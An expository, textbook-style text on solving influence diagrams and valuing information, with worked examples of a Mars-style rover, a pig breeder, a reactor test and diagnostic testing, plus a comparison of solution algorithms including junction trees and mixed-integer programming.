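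By the third visit, a breeder who remembers everything has three test results and two earlier decisions to take into account. These make 32 possible histories, and the policy has to specify what to do after each of them. By a twelfth visit there would be more than eight million. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) points out that deleting useless arrows does not always help, because the number of histories can grow just as fast when every item in them is relevant.

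Lauritzen and Nilsson's limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID, drops the assumption of no-forgetting. The arrows into a decision show exactly what the decision-maker knows and takes into account, so the analyst must draw all of them. A breeder who keeps no records knows only the pig's age and the latest test result, so the diagram has three informational arrows, one from each test to the decision that follows it. Under Shachter's convention, the same drawing would represent a breeder who remembers everything, which would take nine arrows to show in full, so readers need to know which convention an author is using.

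For this pig, forgetting is cheap:

| Policy | Expected profit in kroner |
|---|---|
| Inject every month | 586 |
| Never inject | 669 |
| Inject after every positive test | 718 |
| Best policy without records | 727 |
| Best policy with full records | 729 |

Without records, the breeder's best policy is to do nothing in the first month and then to inject after a positive test. With full records, he injects in the second month only if both tests so far have been positive. In the third month he injects if the latest test is positive or both earlier ones were. Keeping records is worth two kroner a pig. The example is fictitious and covers only four months, so it does not show that records are usually worth so little.

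Teams are another reason to drop the no-forgetting assumption. Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, adapt a classic problem about a shipyard with two docks and two markets. The manager for each market privately negotiates a price for one ship and must accept or reject it without knowing the other's price or decision. Both managers know whether a supervisor has moved equipment from the new dock to the old one, which changes what each ship will cost to build. The managers share the same beliefs and goals, so Detwarasiti and Shachter treat the team as one decision-maker with an imperfect memory. If the analyst put the western manager's decision first and assumed no-forgetting, the diagram would wrongly show the eastern manager as knowing the western price.

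A rover and its operator would also be a team in this sense if someone designed their policies together. Detwarasiti and Shachter point out that Howard and Matheson's original diagrams could represent such situations. Howard and Matheson assumed perfect memory only when solving the diagrams.

The price of dropping no-forgetting is that the best policy becomes harder to find. When the last decision-maker knows everything that has gone before, an analyst can settle the last decision first and work backwards. But the western manager's best policy depends on what the eastern manager will do, and the reverse is also true. Lauritzen and Nilsson's method is to start with some policy for every decision and improve them one at a time, holding the others fixed, until no single change helps. This can stop too early. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) contains a minimal example,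 in which two people each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice and receive a joint payoff:

| | Second chooses 0 | Second chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First chooses 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First chooses 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both start at 0, either of them would reduce the payoff from 0.5 to 0 by switching alone, so the method stops there and never reaches the payoff of 1. This would not happen if the second person could see the first one's choice, because the second would always match the first, and the first would choose 1.

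Working backwards still produces an exact solution for some diagrams without no-forgetting, and Lauritzen and Nilsson give a test for recognising these diagrams. Mauá and colleagues prove that solving the rest is NP-complete, even when the graph has no loops in any direction and no variable has more than three values. No known method is therefore sure to stay fast as such diagrams grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Even the urn game, with players who can neither see the urn nor communicate, is this hard. But this is a worst-case result, and Mauá and colleagues' own algorithm found exact solutions for randomly generated diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of policies.

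An analyst who cannot find the best policy may still be able to show that a given one is close to it. Lauritzen and Nilsson do this for the pig by adding arrows, so that at each decision the breeder also knows the previous month's test result, what he did about it and whether the pig was really ill. No breeder could know the last of these, but the enlarged diagram can be solved exactly, and its best policy earns 732 kroner. Extra information cannot make the best policy worse, so no policy without records can earn more, and the one worth 727 is within five kroner of the best.

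## How a diagram is solved for the best policy

To solve an influence diagram is to find a policy for each of its decisions, such that the policies together give the highest expected utility. A rover with one reading of the rocks has only four policies, so an analyst can try them all:

| After "small" | After "large" | Average hours |
|---|---|---|
| cross | cross | 10.40 |
| cross | detour | 7.04 |
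| detour | cross | 11.36 |
| detour | detour | 8.00 |

The rover should cross after a reading of "small" and drive around the field after a reading of "large".

Trying every policy soon becomes impractical. The pig breeder who keeps full records may face 2 different histories in the first month, 8 in the second and 32 in the third. With two alternatives for each of the 42 histories, he has 2⁴² policies, or more than four trillion. But because he remembers everything, he can work backwards, as in folding back a tree, and choose the better alternative for each history separately, which takes only 42 comparisons. An analyst can do this on the diagram itself without drawing the tree.

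### Removing nodes one at a time

Shenoy credits Scott Olmsted's 1983 Stanford dissertation with the first method for solving a diagram directly. Ross Shachter gave the method a sound mathematical basis in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986). The method requires no-forgetting and a clear order of decisions. The analyst removes nodes one by one until only the value node remains, which then holds the expected utility of the best policy.

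Each kind of node has its own rule for removal:

| Node | When it can go | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Decision or unobserved chance node with no children | At any time | Deletes it, since it cannot affect the value |
| Chance node | When its only child is the value node | Averages the utility over its values |
| Decision node | When its only child is the value node and the decision-maker knows all the value node's other parents | Records the best alternative for each state of information and keeps its utility |
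| Extra value node | When nothing else can go | Adds its function to that of another value node |

When the analyst removes a chance node by averaging over its outcomes, the value node inherits the chance node's parents, because the average may depend on them. A deterministic node needs no averaging, so the analyst substitutes its function into its children.

Because of the condition for removing a decision, the analyst has to work backwards through what the decision-maker knows. The analyst first removes the quantities that nobody will observe, then the last decision, then whatever the decision-maker learns just before it, and so on to the start. An unobserved quantity often has a second child. For example, the size of the rocks affects both the hours and the reading. The analyst has to reverse some of the arrows of such a node before removing it.

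### Reversing an arrow

Suppose an arrow runs from A to B. Let J stand for the parents that only A has, L for the parents that only B has (apart from A itself), and K for the parents they share. The analyst computes two new tables:

P(B | J, K, L) = Σₐ P(A = a | J, K) × P(B | A = a, K, L)

P(A | B, J, K, L) = P(A | J, K) × P(B | A, K, L) / P(B | J, K, L)

The first formula gives the probability of B for someone who does not know A. The second is Bayes' rule. After the reversal the arrow runs from B to A, and each node has inherited the other's parents.

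Shachter illustrates the inheritance with an HIV test. A person's behaviour affects her risk of infection, and the result depends on whether she is infected and which type of test she takes. Reversing the arrow from infection to result changes the parents as follows:

| Node | Parents before | Parents after |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | behaviour | behaviour, type of test, result |
| Result | infection, type of test | behaviour, type of test |

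The new arrows make sense because a person's behaviour is evidence about her test result when she does not know whether she is infected, and how far she should believe the result depends on the type of test. But the extra parents make the tables bigger. If every variable has two values, the table for infection grows from two rows to eight.

The analyst cannot reverse an arrow from A to B if another path of arrows leads from A to B, because the reversed arrow would complete a loop. The analyst must first deal with the arrows along the other path.

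### The rover's best policy

In the rover's diagram, Hours is deterministic, so the analyst can substitute its table into the value node, whose parents then become Rocks and Route. The value node's utilities are −4 for crossing small rocks, −20 for crossing large ones and −8 for the detour.

Route cannot go yet, because the value also depends on the rocks and the rover does not know their size. Rocks cannot go either, because Reading is its child. The analyst therefore reverses the arrow from Rocks to Reading. Neither node has any other parents, so the formulas are short:

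P("small") = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(rocks large | "small") = 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.56 = 1/7

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.44 for a reading of "large", after which the rocks are large with probability 8/11. The diagram now looks like this:

```
(Reading) ------> (Rocks)
    |                |
    v                v
 [Route] -------> <Value>
```

The only child of Rocks is now the value node, so the analyst can average over the size of the rocks. Crossing after "small" takes 6/7 × 4 + 1/7 × 20, or 6.29 hours on average. Crossing after "large" takes 3/11 × 4 + 8/11 × 20, or 15.64 hours. The value node inherits Reading as a parent, and its table, written here in hours, becomes:

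| | Cross | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading "small" | 6.29 | 8 |
| Reading "large" | 15.64 | 8 |

The reading is available before the rover's route is chosen, so the analyst can now remove Route by taking the lower figure in each row and recording the choice. Averaging over Reading, the only variable left, gives 0.56 × 6.29 + 0.44 × 8, or 7.04 hours.

This policy is the best on average, but on 8 trips in 100 the software mistakes large rocks for small ones, and the rover spends 20 hours in the field when it could have driven around it in 8.

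### Observations that a decision can ignore

Some of what a decision-maker knows may be useless for a decision, like the previous player's move in the urn game. Shachter's *Bayes-Ball*, a conference paper from 1998, gives a quick way to find such observations, based on an imaginary ball that bounces around the graph. The ball starts at the value nodes that the decision can affect and moves by these rules:

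| Node it reaches | Arriving from a child | Arriving from a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unobserved chance node | Goes to all parents and all children | Goes to all children |
| Unobserved deterministic node | Goes to all parents | Goes to all children |
| Observed node | Stops | Goes back to all parents |

The decision and everything the decision-maker knows when making it count as observed. An observation that the ball reaches is called requisite, meaning the best choice might depend on it. The decision-maker can ignore the other observations.

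On the rover's diagram, the ball goes from Value up to Hours and on to Rocks. Nobody has observed the rocks, so the ball also bounces down to Reading, which is therefore requisite. Now suppose that the rover has one further piece of information when it chooses a route:

| Further observation | Arrow | Requisite? | Path of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from a second picture | Rocks → Second reading | yes | Down from Rocks |
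| Dust on the lens | Dust → Reading | yes | Down from Rocks to Reading, then up to Dust |
| Copy of the reading in a log, with occasional errors | Reading → Log | no | Stops short of the log, because an observed node never sends the ball to its children |

Dust is requisite because it affects how much the rover should trust the reading, even though dust alone is not evidence about the rocks. The log is evidence about the rocks, but it adds nothing if the rover has the original reading.

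When a diagram has several decisions, the analyst starts with the last one, finds its requisite observations, and then treats it as a deterministic node with only those observations as parents. The analyst then repeats these steps for each earlier decision, working backward. The ball needs to cross each arrow at most once in each direction, so the time required grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

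An observation that is irrelevant to one decision may matter for a later one, so the decision-maker must remember it. *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) gives an example with four decisions in which a quantity observed just before the second decision is irrelevant to it but relevant to the third.

Bayes-Ball uses only the arrows, so it cannot detect independence that exists only in the probabilities. It would class the rover's reading as requisite even if the software were useless. It can therefore keep an observation that the decision-maker does not need, but it never discards one that could raise the expected utility.

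### How the work grows

In Shenoy's medical problem, the physician sees whether a patient has the symptom and then decides whether to treat. Solving the diagram takes 49 arithmetic operations, ten fewer than solving the decision tree. Both methods give the best policy, which is to treat only patients with the symptom. The diagram takes fewer operations because the analyst reverses its arrows one at a time, and each reversal uses only the tables of the two nodes the arrow connects. To prepare the tree, by contrast, the analyst has to compute the probability of every combination of disease, state and symptom.

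Some of the remaining work is unnecessary. In the rover's problem, the analyst divided by 0.56 to reverse the arrow and later multiplied by 0.56 to average over the readings. It is quicker to do neither and to weight the hours by the joint probabilities of rocks and reading:

| | Cross | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading "small" | 0.48 × 4 + 0.08 × 20 = 3.52 | 0.56 × 8 = 4.48 |
| Reading "large" | 0.12 × 4 + 0.32 × 20 = 6.88 | 0.44 × 8 = 3.52 |

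The lower figure in each row gives the same policy as before, and the two lower figures add up to 7.04. Shenoy's own algorithm avoids the divisions in this way. Methods like this are a form of variable elimination. They remove variables from a collection of tables without keeping the graph a valid influence diagram at every step. One drawback is that the analyst never sees the probabilities 1/7 and 8/11, which people may want to check against their own judgement.

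To eliminate a variable, a computer multiplies together all the tables that contain it and then sums or maximises over its values. This produces a new table over all the other variables in those tables. If each variable has two values, every additional one doubles the size of the table, so the time and memory the calculation needs depend mainly on the largest table it creates. The order of elimination can greatly change that table's size, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

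Influence diagrams also allow fewer orders than Bayesian networks. Inference in a network uses only sums, which a computer can carry out in any order. Solving the rover's diagram mixes sums with a maximisation:

Σ over readings [ max over routes [ Σ over rocks [ P(reading, rocks) × U(route, rocks) ] ] ]

If the maximisation came first, outside both sums, the rover would have to choose one route for all readings, and the answer would be 8 hours. If it came last, inside both sums, the answer would be 5.6 hours, which the rover could achieve only if it knew the size of the rocks.

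The restriction can make the tables much larger. Suppose the rover took ten pictures of the field and the errors in the readings were independent, given the size of the rocks. In a Bayesian network, a computer could sum over the readings one at a time, and no table would need more than two variables. In the influence diagram, it must eliminate Rocks before Route and the readings. Rocks shares a table with each of them, so eliminating it produces a table over ten readings and a route, with 2,048 entries. With twenty pictures, the table would have about two million. An analyst who noticed that only the number of "large" readings matters could replace the ten readings with a count that has 11 possible values. Bayes-Ball would not find this shortcut, since each reading is evidence about the rocks.

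Jensen and colleagues organise the calculation with a junction tree. They group the variables into overlapping clusters and connect the clusters in a tree, so that a variable found in two clusters is also in every cluster between them. Starting with the outermost clusters, the computer eliminates the variables that the next cluster does not contain, then passes the resulting table to that next cluster. In their "strong" junction tree, this procedure also respects the order in which the decision-maker acts and learns.

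Their example has 12 uncertain quantities and 4 decisions. If each had two values, a table of all combinations would have 65,536 entries. The junction tree has nine clusters, the largest with five variables, and their tables would have 112 entries in total.

The saving is this large because most variables in the example interact with only a few others. When many variables interact, or a late decision depends on a long history, the clusters become large. *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2012) describes the method as typically infeasible for all but very small influence diagrams, because the restricted order makes the tables too big for a computer's memory.

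### Decision Programming

All these methods settle one decision, or one state of information, at a time. They fail if a limit applies to the whole policy. Suppose the mission's managers allow at most a 5 per cent chance that the rover crosses large rocks. The policy worth 7.04 hours has an 8 per cent chance of this, so the limit rules it out, and the rover must always take the detour. Comparing 6.29 hours with 8 cannot reveal the problem, because the limit applies to the total risk over both readings. Budgets shared by several projects cause the same difficulty, as do teams whose members cannot communicate.

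*Decision Programming for Mixed-Integer Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (Salo, Andelmin and Oliveira, 2019) handles such cases by choosing the whole policy at once. The method turns the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can then solve the program.

In the rover's case, the program has four variables for the policy, one for each combination of reading and route. Each variable is 1 if the policy chooses that route after that reading, and 0 otherwise. For each reading, exactly one of the two must be 1. There are also eight paths, one for every combination of rocks, reading and route. A path *s* has a probability p(s), which is the product of the entries in the chance nodes' tables, and a utility U(s). A further variable x(s) can be 1 only if the policy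 makes the choice on that path. The software then solves:

maximise Σ p(s) × U(s) × x(s)

This version of the program comes from *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023). It requires positive utilities. With the rover's negative utilities, the software could set every x(s) to 0 and score zero, which is better than −7.04. Adding 21 to every utility prevents this without changing which policy is best.

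An analyst can now impose the 5 per cent limit as one more linear constraint. The analyst can also change the objective to conditional value-at-risk, which is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as the worst fifth. Under the policy worth 7.04 hours, the worst fifth of trips averages 12.8 hours, compared with 8 hours if the rover always takes the detour, so managers who cared only about bad trips would choose the detour. The analyst can also find the second-best policy by adding a constraint that excludes the best one and solving the program again.

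The solver first lets the policy variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives an upper limit on the expected utility. It uses such limits to discard large groups of policies without examining each one. The result is exact even when no-forgetting does not hold. For instance, in the game where two people each choose 0 or 1, the solver would find the payoff of 1, whereas improving one policy at a time can stop at 0.5.

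Decision Programming needs a variable for every path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues, in *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019), build the program from the clusters of a junction tree instead. They also prove that the version with fractional values still gives the exact answer for a class called soluble diagrams, and for no others. *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (2023) explains that using probabilities for each cluster, rather than for whole paths, makes the program smaller.

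In *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) also reduce the number of variables, by using one variable for two paths that differ only in quantities nobody observes. This works because such paths must be switched on or off together. For the rover, it reduces the eight path variables to four, since paths that differ only in the size of the rocks share a variable.

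They compared the three approaches on a problem about inspecting and maintaining a turbine, with nine uncertain quantities and two decisions. Each quantity is continuous, and the analyst divides its range into a few intervals. The computer had 16 gigabytes of memory and an hour for each of 50 randomly generated versions. With the solver's default settings, the average times were:

| Intervals per quantity | Terho and colleagues | Junction tree | Decision Programming |
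|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 6 s |
| 3 | 2.6 s | 42 s | out of memory |
| 4 | 49 s | 758 s (10 of 50 solved) | out of memory |
| 5 | 303 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| 6 | 1,111 s | out of memory | out of memory |

With six intervals there are 6⁹ × 3² paths, or about 91 million. The decision-maker observes only five of the nine quantities, so the new program needs about 70,000 variables. Changing the solver settings cut the program's solution time for this case from 1,111 seconds to 322.

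The new program was also much faster on a version of the oil prospector's problem in which he chooses from several tests before deciding whether to drill. With six tests, the new program took 10 seconds, the junction tree 804 and Decision Programming 1,878. With seven, only the new program finished within the hour, taking 107 seconds, and with eight it ran out of memory.

These tests come from the new program's inventors, who designed it for problems with many unobserved quantities and few decisions. It is less useful when the decision-maker observes nearly everything. If the prospector sees the result of each test before ordering the next, the junction tree is more efficient, and it also performs very well on problems with a repeating structure, such as the pig breeder's. Terho and colleagues conclude that no approach is fastest on every type of problem and that analysts still lack good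 guidance on which to choose.

The choice of objective also affects how far an analyst can simplify the diagram before solving it. Terho and colleagues point out that an observation that is useless for maximising expected utility may become useful when the objective is conditional value-at-risk, or when there is a limit on the probability of some outcome. An analyst who has deleted arrows with Bayes-Ball may therefore need to restore them before adding a limit on risk.

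## What information is worth and how a choice to gather it is drawn

An observation that passes the Bayes-Ball test may still be worth very little. To put a figure on it, an analyst solves the diagram twice, once with the informational arrow from the observation to the decision and once without it. The difference is the value of information. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, take the definition from a paper that Ronald Howard published in 1966:

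value of X for D = (best expected utility with X → D) − (best expected utility without X → D)

This leaves out whatever the observation costs. For the rover at the field of rocks, the figures are:

| What the rover knows when it chooses | Best policy | Average hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this field | Always detour | 8.00 |
| The reading | Cross after "small", detour after "large" | 7.04 |
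| The size of the rocks | Cross if small, detour if large | 5.60 |

The image is worth 8 − 7.04 = 0.96 hours, or about 58 minutes. Learning the size of the rocks for certain would be worth 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 hours. This is the value of clairvoyance, and no report on the rocks from a camera, satellite or human expert could be worth more to the rover.

Clairvoyance is worth less to a rover that already has a reading, because the reading provides some of the same information. It is worth 7.04 − 5.6 = 1.44 hours on average, but the amount depends on the reading. After "small", the rover would otherwise cross, and a clairvoyant has a 1 in 7 chance of saving it 12 hours, which is worth 1.71 hours. After "large", it would otherwise detour, and the chance is 3 in 11 of saving 4 hours, which is worth 1.09 hours.

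When there are several decisions, the value of information depends on when it arrives. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which somebody receives a report that may mean a fire. They can check for smoke, which reduces the value of the outcome by 20 units, and then decide whether to call for help. Somebody else may have tampered with the alarm. Knowing about the tampering is worth 1.3 units just before the decision to call, and 1.7 before the decision to check for smoke. To model the earlier arrival, the analyst has to add an arrow from the tampering to each decision, since a decision-maker with a perfect memory will still know about it when deciding whether to call.

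### Why it is never negative, and when it is zero

Suppose a report *y* arrives before a choice. Write V(a, y) for the expected utility of alternative *a* after that report, and a* for the best choice without any report. Whatever the report is, the best choice after it is at least as good as a*:

max over a of V(a, y) ≥ V(a*, y)

Averaging both sides over the possible reports, weighted by probability, makes the left side the expected utility with the report and the right side the expected utility without it. The difference therefore cannot be negative. The argument extends to any number of decisions, because the decision-maker can ignore the report, so every policy possible without the arrow is still possible with it.

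The proof is about averages, so it allows for the 8 trips in 100 when the software mistakes large rocks for small ones and the rover would have been better off without a camera. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker knows how reliable the report is. If the software were right only 60 per cent of the time, but the designers believed it was right 80 per cent of the time, the rover would still cross whenever the software reported "small". It would then average 8.48 hours, about half an hour worse than with no camera.

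A rover whose designers knew the true figure would do better by ignoring the camera. After a reading of "small", the probability of large rocks would fall from 0.4 to 0.31, but crossing would still take 8.9 hours on average, compared with 8 for the detour. The reading would be evidence about the rocks, but it would be worth nothing because neither possible reading would change the route. In this example, the software is worth something only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

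The same reasoning explains why the value of information is a poor measure of how uncertain somebody is. Here is the value of clairvoyance for fields with different probabilities of large rocks:

| Probability of large rocks | Best choice without information | Hours without information | Hours with clairvoyance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | cross | 5.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | either | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
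| 0.40 | detour | 8.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | detour | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | detour | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 |

The rover is most uncertain about the rocks at 0.50, but clairvoyance is worth most at 0.25, where the two routes are equally good.

The rover's utility is minus the hours, so the value of information is also the longest time worth spending to get it. If utility is not proportional to the time or money spent, subtraction does not give this limit directly. The analyst has to find the amount that would make the decision-maker indifferent between spending it to get the information and going without.

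Flexibility can substitute for information. Shachter points out that the vacationer who would pay for a perfect forecast might do just as well at a resort with many activities, where she can choose each morning after looking at the sky.

Controlling a quantity has a different value from knowing it. In the fire example, the expected utility is −22.6 initially, −20.9 for somebody who knows from the start whether there was tampering, and −20.7 for somebody who can decide whether tampering happens. But for somebody who could make or prevent smoke without knowing whether there was a fire, it would be −23.2, which is worse than having no control, because smoke would no longer be a sign of fire.

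### Why values do not add

If the rover takes a second picture, with errors independent of those in the first, its average time falls from 7.04 hours to 6.66. Each picture is worth 0.96 hours by itself, but the two together are worth only 1.34 because they partly duplicate each other, as two opinions from similarly trained experts might.

Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than separately. In Shachter's contest, the prize depends on whether two fair coins match. Suppose a person wins 1 for correctly guessing "match" or "no match". With no information, they win half the time. Seeing one coin doesn't improve their odds, so each coin alone is worth zero. Seeing both lets them win every time, so the two together are worth 0.5.

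Values do add up if the analyst calculates each one given the information that came before it. The rover's image is worth 0.96 hours and clairvoyance after the image is worth 1.44 hours, which add up to the 2.4 hours that clairvoyance is worth alone. The value of an observation therefore depends on what else the decision-maker knows.

An analyst who considers tests one at a time may reject a good plan. Bielza and colleagues describe a physician who can test a patient's urine or blood for diabetes. Neither test alone might be worth its cost, yet the best plan could be to test the urine first and then the blood if the urine test is positive. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one patient in ten has diabetes, and that treatment gains 100 units for a diabetic and loses 30 for anyone else. The blood test is always right and costs 12 units. The urine test costs 1 unit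 and is positive for 90 per cent of diabetics and 40 per cent of others.

| Plan | Expected gain per patient |
|---|---|
| No test, no treatment | 0 |
| Blood test for everybody | −2.0 |
| Urine test only | −1.0 |
| Urine test, then blood test if positive | 2.6 |

A positive urine test raises the probability of diabetes only to 0.2, too low to justify treatment, so the urine test alone does not change the treatment decision. But it identifies the 45 per cent of patients for whom the blood test is worth its price. A method that improves one decision at a time, such as Lauritzen and Nilsson's, can therefore get stuck at "no tests" if it starts there.

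### When an observation can have value at all

Bayes-Ball identifies useless observations using only the diagram's arrows. Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a similar procedure finds every observation that an analyst can rule out this way.

Write Fa(D) for a decision D together with its parents, and U(D) for the value nodes that D can affect. An observation X is nonrequisite for D, the opposite of requisite, if the graph guarantees that

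X is independent of U(D), given Fa(D) without X

The analyst deletes an informational arrow whose source is nonrequisite, rechecks the remaining arrows, and repeats until none can be deleted. The order of deletion does not affect the result. If the arrow from X to D is deleted, X has zero value for D whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If the arrow remains, X has positive value for at least one set of probabilities and utilities.

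The repetition is necessary because deleting one arrow can make another useless. For example, a satellite might take a blurred image of the field and choose a code to send to the rover, which can measure the rocks exactly when it arrives. The code adds nothing to the measurement, so the analyst deletes its arrow into Route. The choice of code now affects nothing, so the image is no help in making it, and the analyst can delete the arrow from the image into that choice too.

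Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown in 2000 that these deletions never reduce the best expected utility. Van Merwijk and colleagues add the converse, that every remaining arrow from a chance node can matter, and prove it by constructing probabilities and utilities for which it does. With one decision, X can be a fair coin toss, where utility is 1 if the choice matches X and 0 otherwise. Observing X is then worth 0.5, because it raises the best expected utility from 0.5 to 1.

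With two decisions, a later choice may make up for ignorance at an earlier one, so simple matching may not work. They solve this by letting the first choice determine which of several random bits the second decision-maker sees. The second decision-maker earns 1 for naming a bit and giving its value, and can guarantee this only by naming the bit they have seen. The bit they name therefore shows what the first choice was. A match between the first choice and X earns another 1, and the first decision-maker can guarantee a match only by observing X.

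One of the theorem's two main conditions is that the graph must be soluble, meaning that the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one does not depend on the rules followed at earlier ones. No-forgetting guarantees this, but some diagrams with forgetting are also soluble. The game in which two people each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice is not soluble.

The other condition is that X must be a chance node, not an earlier decision. Suppose the second player in that game can see the first player's choice. The graph is now soluble and the procedure keeps the arrow, but the arrow is worth nothing, because both players can already earn the maximum without it by choosing 1.

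Observing an earlier decision can be valuable if that decision carries information. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) give an example in which one decision-maker sees a coin and makes a choice, and another sees only that choice and wins by correctly saying how the coin landed. Seeing the choice is worth 0.5, since the first decision-maker can use it to signal the result. The graph of this example is insoluble. Lee and Bareinboim's criterion can show that some observations in such graphs are useless, but nobody knows whether it finds all of them. Carey and colleagues prove that one of the criterion's requirements is necessary for a wide class of graphs, and leave open whether the others are.

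The criterion is most useful for ruling out information that cannot help a decision. Carey and colleagues describe a recruiter who wants their candidates to be hired. If an applicant's gender affects hiring only through the recruiter's choice, the recruiter can ignore gender and still do as well as possible. If the graph also has an arrow from gender straight to hiring, perhaps because the employer discriminates, the recruiter may get more people hired by discriminating too, depending on the numbers in the model.

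Van Merwijk and colleagues have added the procedure to *pycid*, a free software library, and applied it to a machine that receives a person's orders.

### A report that exists only if somebody orders it

In all these comparisons, the analyst adds or deletes the arrow. If the decision-maker can choose whether to gather information, the diagram needs a decision node for that choice, with its own cost. Solving the diagram then evaluates ordering a test like any other action. The best policy includes the test only if later choices can use the result.

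A chance node must always take one of its listed values, but a test that nobody orders has no result. If the only values were "good" and "bad", the decision-maker would appear to have a result even after declining the test, and would never have a reason to pay for it. The usual solution is to add a third value, "not available", which the node takes with probability 1 when nobody has ordered the test.

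In Shachter's diagram, the oil prospector can order a seismic test, a cheaper experimental test or neither. The test report equals the true seismic structure after the seismic test, the experimental result after the experimental test, and "not available" otherwise. The seismic structure is a separate node that has a value whether or not the prospector orders a test.

The two nodes are worth keeping separate because a separate report leaves the original network unchanged. Bielza and colleagues point out that adding an artificial "not available" value to a node is difficult when the node has chance nodes as children, since the analyst must then invent probabilities for each child in that case.

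Gathering information can also do harm. In another of Shachter's examples, a patient may have a form of encephalitis that is likely to kill her without treatment, but the treatment has serious side effects. A biopsy would help her decide, but it removes brain tissue and can cause severe complications. The biopsy affects her quality of life both through what the doctors learn and through the complications. The value of information includes only the first effect, so the proof that it is never negative does not apply to the biopsy as a whole.

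### The reactor problem as a diagram

The electric utility's choice of reactor has the same structure. The firm can test the components of the advanced design for 1 billion dollars before it decides what to build.

```
[Test?] -----> (Result) -----> [Build?]
   |              ^                |
   v              |                v
<Test cost>   (Advanced) -----> <Profit> <----- (Conventional)
```

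Advanced and Conventional stand for how each design would perform. The drawing omits an arrow from Result to Profit, which carries the artificial penalty for building the advanced design after a bad result. Result has four values:

| Result | No test | Test, design would succeed | Test, limited accident | Test, major accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| Good | 0 | 0.182 | 0.565 | 0.437 |
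| Excellent | 0 | 0.818 | 0.147 | 0.250 |
| No report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To solve the diagram, the analyst first averages over Conventional, which gives that design an expected profit of 7.760 billion. The analyst then reverses the arrow from Advanced to Result, averages over Advanced, and chooses the best design for each of the four results. The choices match those in the decision tree, with "no report" in place of the branch without a test. The expected profit is 9.130 billion with the test and 7.760 billion without it, so the test is worth 1.370 billion. After paying for the test, the best plan yields an expected 8.130 billion.

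Clairvoyance about the advanced design would be worth $2.80 billion, about twice as much as the test. Clairvoyance about the conventional design would be worth only $0.19 billion, because the firm is already 98 per cent sure it would succeed.

The diagram is compact, but it includes many unnecessary scenarios. Multiplying the number of values in each node (2 for Test, 4 for Result, 3 for Build, 3 for Advanced and 2 for Conventional) gives 144 scenarios, while the decision tree has only 21. Half of the 144 are contradictory, such as an excellent result from a test that nobody ran, or a test with no report. Many of the others differ only in something irrelevant, such as how an advanced reactor would have performed when the firm builds a conventional one.

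Bielza and colleagues call such problems asymmetric and distinguish three ways in which scenarios can differ. Some scenarios may lack a chance variable, such as the reactor's performance when no reactor is built. Some may lack an alternative, such as the advanced design after a bad test result. The order of events may also vary, since the firm sees a result before building only if it has run the test. A tree handles all three by leaving out the branches that do not apply. *Structuring conditional relationships in influence diagrams* (1993) was written because many analysts preferred trees for highly asymmetric problems, according to its abstract.

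### Remedies

That 1993 paper, by Smith, Holtzman and Matheson, keeps the influence diagram but replaces the tables inside its nodes with small trees. In the tree for Result, the branch "no test" leads straight to "no report", regardless of how the reactor would perform. The tree for Build makes the artificial penalty unnecessary. Bielza and Shenoy, in *A Comparison of Graphical Techniques for Asymmetric Decision Problems*, like the trees' expressiveness but worry that the same fact has to appear in several of them. Forgetting to remove an impossible branch makes the computer do needless work, and removing a possible one by mistake may produce the wrong answer.

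Covaliu and Oliver's sequential decision diagram adds a second graph, whose arrows show what happens next and under what condition. An arrow labelled "test" leads from Test to Result, and another labelled "no test" leads from Test to Build. This graph needs no artificial value and represents all 21 scenarios with six paths. But the probabilities still require an ordinary influence diagram, and the two graphs can list different possible values for Result.

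Shenoy's valuation networks list the permitted combinations in separate nodes. For the reactor, the computer works only with the 11 of 24 combinations of test, result and design that are possible. But this method cannot record that the advanced design's performance is irrelevant to a firm that builds something else. Removing the performance variable took 80 arithmetic operations, compared with 39 using Smith, Holtzman and Matheson's trees. Bielza and Shenoy also find the networks harder to read. All these methods give the same policy and the same value, 8.130 billion.

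The problem is much harder with several optional tests, because the physician must also choose their order. In *Decision analysis networks*, Díez, Luque and colleagues (2014) work out that an ordinary influence diagram for 12 tests would need 12 decisions with 13 options each, 12 nodes for results, and 66 artificial value nodes to prevent the physician from repeating a test or resuming after stopping. Adding a thirteenth test would take about as much effort as rebuilding the diagram.

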